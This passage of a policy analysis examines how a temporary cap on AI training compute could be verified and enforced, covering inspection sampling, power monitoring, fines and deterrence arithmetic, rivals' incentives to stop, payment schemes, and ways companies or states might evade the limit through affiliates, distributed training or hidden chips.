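A fourteen-day limit gives the inspector much less time. Sixty samples spread evenly over the period would be about four a day. At that rate, the inspector would have a 48% chance of catching a buyer who used 5% of its chip-hours for undeclared work within the first three days. Taking 20 samples a day would raise this to about 95%, but it would require almost five times as many staff and machines during those days.

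Findings may also arrive too late. If it takes five days to obtain the data, re-run a sample and hear the buyer's explanation, the inspector can't confirm a violation in the final five days of the limit until after it has ended. PJM had the same problem with its meter data during Winter Storm Elliott.

Power monitoring could be faster. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the hardest disguise to detect hid 56% of training runs for an hour but only 13% for a day. If those results held at real sites, an inspector would usually get a warning on the first day of the limit and could send someone to check the site.

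Much of the work therefore has to happen before the order. Inspectors need a list of clusters, installed meters, recordings of normal work and accounts on the company's systems. Kimpson found that using a recording from a single day as the baseline wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, so inspectors can't make good recordings on the morning the limit begins. The AI Futures Project also recommends vetting auditors and agreeing on their access in advance.

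Buyers should have to keep job logs, checkpoints and network records for several months after the limit, with copies of the logs and power readings held outside the company. That would let inspectors finish their checks later. It wouldn't stop a violation in time, but would make one much harder to hide permanently.

### Domestic companies and rival states

A government can enter the data centres of companies on its own territory, demand records, question staff under oath and protect whistleblowers. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors, backed by these powers, should be enough for domestic rules. It also thinks companies are unlikely to physically tamper with their own data centres to deceive an auditor.

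That seems right for the largest American developers, which have many employees and a lot to lose. For a first domestic limit, the government could rely on provider records, rack counts, power meters and auditors, and use workload classifiers only to decide where to look. It doesn't have to wait for the tamper-proof hardware that Petrie and colleagues propose.

Rival governments can't rely on each other's police or courts. A state that wanted to cheat could forge company records, threaten whistleblowers, alter chips before installing them or build a secret data centre. Inspectors would therefore have to check both that known data centres are doing only what their owners declare and that there are no large undeclared ones.

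The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at known sites. It would combine chip tracking, intelligence, whistleblower reports and short-notice inspections to find undeclared sites. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for hidden data centres, because several small sites could work together on one training run.

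Inspectors can count chips and install cameras without new technology if the host country lets them in. Re-running another country's work is much harder, because both sides have to trust that the cluster won't leak military or commercial secrets. Scher and Thiergart also expected workloads to be hard to classify from power readings if a well-resourced state was trying to deceive the inspectors. The newer experiments make this classification look more feasible, but none tested how well a state could disguise its work.

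The AI Futures Project wants governments to develop network taps and other hardware checks before they negotiate an agreement. If governments had to act without these checks, it says, each country might need to shut down most of its GPUs temporarily. Power meters could confirm the shutdown, but only at sites inspectors knew about.

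## What would stop buyers from defying the limit or moving the work elsewhere?

Inspectors may catch a buyer that keeps training, but the buyer will comply only if it expects to lose more than it gains by defying the limit. The daily fines in the two House bills are probably too small to deter a leading developer. Taking away what the developer gained would work better, as would good evidence that its rivals have stopped.

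### Fines and the price of compute

A buyer who cares only about money complies when

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance that the regulator catches the buyer and makes the penalty stick, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is the gain from continuing.

The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine is $10 million per violation per day. Renting 100,000 chips at $3.38 per chip-hour costs about $8.1 million a day, so a buyer could treat the fine as a surcharge that slightly more than doubles the price of its compute.

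A buyer that stops usually has to keep paying for its chips, so it wastes $8.1 million of chip time a day. *G* is therefore at least $8.1 million a day, plus the value of a day's lead over rivals. Even if the lead is worth nothing, a $10 million fine deters the buyer only if *p* is above 81%. The Kill Switch Act's $20 million fine lowers that threshold to 41%.

The value of a day's lead is very uncertain. For scale, Anthropic has agreed to pay about $41 million a day for the Colossus data centres. The table shows the daily fine needed to deter a buyer with 100,000 chips, based on assumed values for the lead and assumed chances of a penalty.

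| Value of a day's lead | Penalty certain | 50% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $8 million | $16 million | $81 million |
| $10 million | $18 million | $36 million | $181 million |
| $40 million | $48 million | $96 million | $481 million |
| $100 million | $108 million | $216 million | $1,081 million |

A $10 million fine is large enough in only one of these twelve cases, and a $20 million fine in three.

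The chance of a penalty, *p*, is also lower than the chance of detection. If inspectors have a 95% chance of finding a violation, a 70% chance of proving it and an 80% chance of winning in court, *p* is only about 53%.

A fixed fine deters large buyers least. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has 550,000 AI chips, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. They would rent for about $45 million a day at the H100 price, and probably for more because they are newer chips. A court might count several violations a day and multiply the fine, but a company deciding whether to obey can't be sure a court would.

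A charge per chip-hour would grow with the size of the violation, as gas companies' charges per therm do. If the charge were ten times the rental price, running 100,000 chips through a fourteen-day stop would cost about $1.1 billion. With a 50% chance of a penalty, the charge would deter a buyer who valued a day's lead at less than $32 million.

### Taking back the gain

A regulator could make the buyer return to the last checkpoint from before the order and delete everything it trained afterwards. The buyer would then keep its gain only if it wasn't caught, so the fine needed to deter it falls from *G*/*p* to *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*. With a lead worth $40 million a day and a 90% chance of a penalty, that fine drops from $53 million a day to about $5 million. With a 10% chance, it drops only from $481 million to $433 million. Deletion therefore helps much only when inspection is already strong.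 Even then, the buyer's researchers would remember what they had learned, and inspectors would have to look for hidden copies.

If the penalty were a suspension of the model, the regulator would not have to put a price on the lead. For each day of illegal training, the regulator could bar the buyer from training or using the model for *k* days. If a day lost matters as much as a day gained, the buyer should comply when *p* × *k* is greater than 1, where *p* is the chance of a penalty. With a one-in-four chance, each day of violation would need a suspension of more than four days, and a full fourteen-day violation would need more than 56. But a suspension is also an order to stop, and a buyer that has already ignored one such order might ignore another.

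Cutting off chip deliveries would hurt a developer more. If its compute normally doubles every year, six months without deliveries would leave it with 71% of the compute it would otherwise have had. Cloud providers could also stop renting to the developer, though that might shut down services used by millions of people. Companies may doubt that a government would go through with it, so the threat may not deter them much.

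The FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to ten years in prison for a wilful violation might deter executives more than its fines, because shareholders bear the cost of a fine. It would also give engineers a strong reason to refuse an illegal instruction. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person knew about the violation. This would be easier if a named officer had to sign a daily statement of how many chips were running, since knowingly lying to the federal government is already a crime. The law should protect employees who report a violation promptly, or the threat of prison could keep them quiet.

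### Would a company stop if its rivals did?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a race in which everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but a company that slows down alone risks losing. That description fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company does better by continuing even when it is certain that its rivals have stopped. It also fits an assurance game, in which a company would rather stop if its rivals do, and continues only because it fears they won't.

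The table gives illustrative scores for one company facing one rival. Higher is better.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 | 4 |
| The company continues and its rival stops | 4 | 3 |
| Both continue | 2 | 2 |
| The company stops and its rival continues | 0 | 0 |

If the company thinks its rival will stop with probability *q*, then in the assurance game stopping is worth 4*q* on average and continuing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so stopping is better when *q* is more than two-thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, continuing is better whatever the value of *q*.

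A company with several rivals will find it harder to be confident that they will all stop. If it has four, each with an independent 90% chance of stopping, the chance that all four stop is only 66%, which is just too low to persuade it to stop too. If each chance is 98%, the chance that all four stop is 92%. Better inspection that raised the company's confidence in each rival could therefore persuade it to stop without a larger penalty.

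Anthropic has described its own position as an assurance game. In June 2026, its *When AI builds itself* called for systems that would let developers check whether others had stopped. If these existed, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". But it also warned that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" because a company that carries on could inherit the lead, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Both descriptions can be true if Anthropic would rather stop along with the others but suspects that one of them wouldn't stop.

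The offer is weaker than a promise, because the systems don't exist yet and Amodei has since rejected a pause. Anthropic also wants well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, so a purely American limit wouldn't meet its terms. Still, OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay show that leading developers will sometimes hold back even when no rival does. They would be unlikely to do so in a pure prisoner's dilemma.

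Penalties and assurance reinforce each other. A fine too small to stop a company in an active race may be enough once the company can see that its rivals have stopped. Suppose the expected penalty takes 1.5 points off the company's score in the prisoner's dilemma whenever it continues. If its rival stops, the company now does better to stop too, scoring 3 rather than 2.5. It still does better to continue if its rival continues, scoring 0.5 rather than 0. The penalty has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

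### Publishing compliance as it happens

The regulator could publish, every hour, whether each buyer was within its limit. This would reassure the companies that had stopped and reduce the reward for cheating. If rivals see a violation within a day and are then free to resume, the violator gains about a day's lead. One day is 3.5% of the 100,000-chip run, while fourteen days of secret training would be almost half.

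A false alarm could end the limit. If the regulator tests only five compliant buyers daily, with a 1% false alarm rate per test, there is about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm in fourteen days. The regulator should therefore confirm a violation before publishing it. The order should also keep the other buyers stopped while the regulator deals with the violator, although they will find this harder to accept as the days pass.

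The regulator would only need to publish whether each company is "within the limit", "over the limit" or "not yet confirmed". Exact chip counts could reveal how busy a company's products are.

### Paying buyers to stop

Electricity customers get paid for demand response, and a government could pay AI companies the same way. If half of the compute that the five leading developers used at the end of 2025 went idle for fourteen days, paying for it at $3.38 per chip-hour would cost about $3.5 billion.

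An interruptible contract would be cheaper. A 4% discount on rent would cover the chip time lost to one full 14-day stop a year, since 14 days is 3.8% of a year. The discount wouldn't compensate a developer for losing its lead, but that loss is small if its rivals stop too. Payment therefore makes the most sense alongside a limit that binds everyone. It would probably do more to persuade cloud providers and smaller customers, who care mainly about the rent.

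Paying buyers for each chip they switch off would invite abuse. Suppose a buyer has 10,000 idle chips and runs pointless work on them during the two weeks used to set its baseline. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity costs about $280,000. If the government then pays the rental price to switch those chips off for two weeks, the buyer collects $11.4 million.

A discount on rent is much harder to exploit, because a buyer has to spend $96 to save $4. It would slightly encourage companies to rent more compute. Companies that own their chips wouldn't get the discount, so they would have to accept the limit without compensation.

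### Splitting the work among companies

A buyer may also obey the order at its own sites while having the work done elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares splitting a training run among cloud providers to financial structuring, in which people split a large payment to avoid anti-money-laundering reports.

Ownership rules can close much of this route by adding related accounts together. US export controls already have such a rule, though it isn't in force. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that some companies on export blacklists had set up affiliates to trade under other names. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) responded by extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, "individually or in the aggregate". The rule would therefore cover a firm owned 30% by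 one listed company and 20% by another. The bureau published the rule in September 2025 and suspended it six weeks later, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until January 10, 2027. As a result, there is little evidence of how well the rule works.

A company with a 49% stake would escape an ownership test, and so would a developer that controls a data centre through a long lease. The November 2026 rule on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres is broader. It covers computing provided "to or for" such companies, including those whose ultimate parent is in a restricted country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The word "for" should cover computing obtained through an intermediary. A compute limit could use both tests, counting the chips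 of every company that is at least half owned by the buyer and any other chips used on the buyer's behalf.

An independent company could still train a model while the limit was in force and sell it to the buyer afterwards. If that company were under the limit too, its own cap would restrict the work. Otherwise, the regulator could require buyers to declare any models and training data they acquired in the months after the limit ended.

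### Training across distant sites

Training methods that need less communication between chips let developers spread a run over distant sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which a developer links several clusters, from decentralised training, in which many independent participants contribute their own chips.

Training a model across several sites is becoming routine for big companies. In April 2026 Google reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that models trained with this method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are building networks to connect clusters in different buildings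 and regions, because single sites are running short of power and space.

Splitting the work across several data centres defeats a limit on the size of each one, but not a cap on each buyer, because all of a buyer's known chips count towards the cap wherever they are. Under such a cap, splitting the work helps the buyer only if some of its sites are secret.

Decentralised projects are much smaller. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over the ordinary internet without needing approval to join. The training run used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.5% of the 10²⁶ FLOP example run. In July, *Agora* (2026) reported an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained over 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer chips. The system was 63% as efficient as a conventional H100 cluster. By the usual estimate, the run used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP.

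At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the largest decentralised training runs at about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks decentralised methods could work at frontier scale but doubts that these projects will gather enough chips this decade.

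A wealthy developer that secretly bought its own hardware would be a more serious threat than volunteers. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that such a developer could exceed existing compute thresholds by using sites too small to require registration, though at a much higher cost. Chip registries would help because spreading a run across sites wastes compute and therefore takes more chips. Rahman would combine them with whistleblower programmes, inspections and ordinary intelligence work. Rahman's estimates extrapolate well beyond any published training run.

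A truly decentralised run would remain hard to stop because no single operator could switch it off. A government could order the organisers to stop and forbid large buyers from taking part, but volunteers in other countries might carry on.

### Moving abroad or off the register

A domestic order can cover a domestic company's chips in every country, because the company's executives and bank accounts are at home. An order that covered only domestic data centres would give companies a reason to move their most important runs abroad. However, few sites could make room for a 100,000-chip run at short notice, since Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest data centres held about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

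American export rules don't stop developers from moving the work abroad. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. But Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying users headquartered in the United States, which could include the developers that a domestic limit would target. Exporters have to report these shipments, so the government should know where the chips went. A domestic order wouldn't cover foreign developers unless their own governments joined it.

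Unregistered chips are harder to deal with. Scher and Thiergart warn that governments may need to monitor fairly small sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips. Tracking new chips from the factory wouldn't find those that smugglers had already moved or that companies had bought before the register began.

### Research that needs few chips

No cap on compute would stop researchers from thinking, reading or running small experiments. In April 2026, Anthropic had AI agents work on the open problem of whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% with about $18,000 of compute, which at $3.38 per chip-hour is about three minutes of computing on 100,000 chips. However,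 the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

Better algorithms also let a developer get more from the chips it is still allowed to use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* therefore suggests that an expert panel regularly revise compute thresholds, using tests of what models can do. These revisions would help with a long limit, but a two-week limit would not need them.

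### How much escape is tolerable?

A two-week limit can tolerate far more escape than a one-year limit. The table compares three kinds of escape at constant rates, assuming each hidden chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The volunteer network is the largest that Epoch AI found in late 2025. Percentages are shares of the 10²⁶ FLOP example run.

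| Escape | Over 14 days | Over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 hidden chips | 2.4% of the run | 63% |
| The largest volunteer network | 1.1% of the run | 28% |
| Better algorithms | 4% less compute needed | 67% less |

During a fourteen-day limit, all three are small compared with one large buyer openly ignoring the order, so inspectors should spend most of their effort on the biggest known clusters. Over a year, however, hidden sites could produce a large model, and the volunteer network would probably grow.

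The chance of getting caught rises with time too, as Rahman points out. If a hidden site has a 2% chance of discovery each day, inspectors have a 25% chance of finding it within fourteen days and a 99.9% chance within a year. A cheat might use more hardware to finish training sooner, but inspectors would then have more hardware to find.

A limit imposed at short notice also gives buyers little time to prepare ways around it. A company with three days' notice can't build a secret data centre, and would have trouble finding 100,000 spare chips abroad. But if the government issued an order every few months, companies would have good reason to arrange extra capacity in advance.
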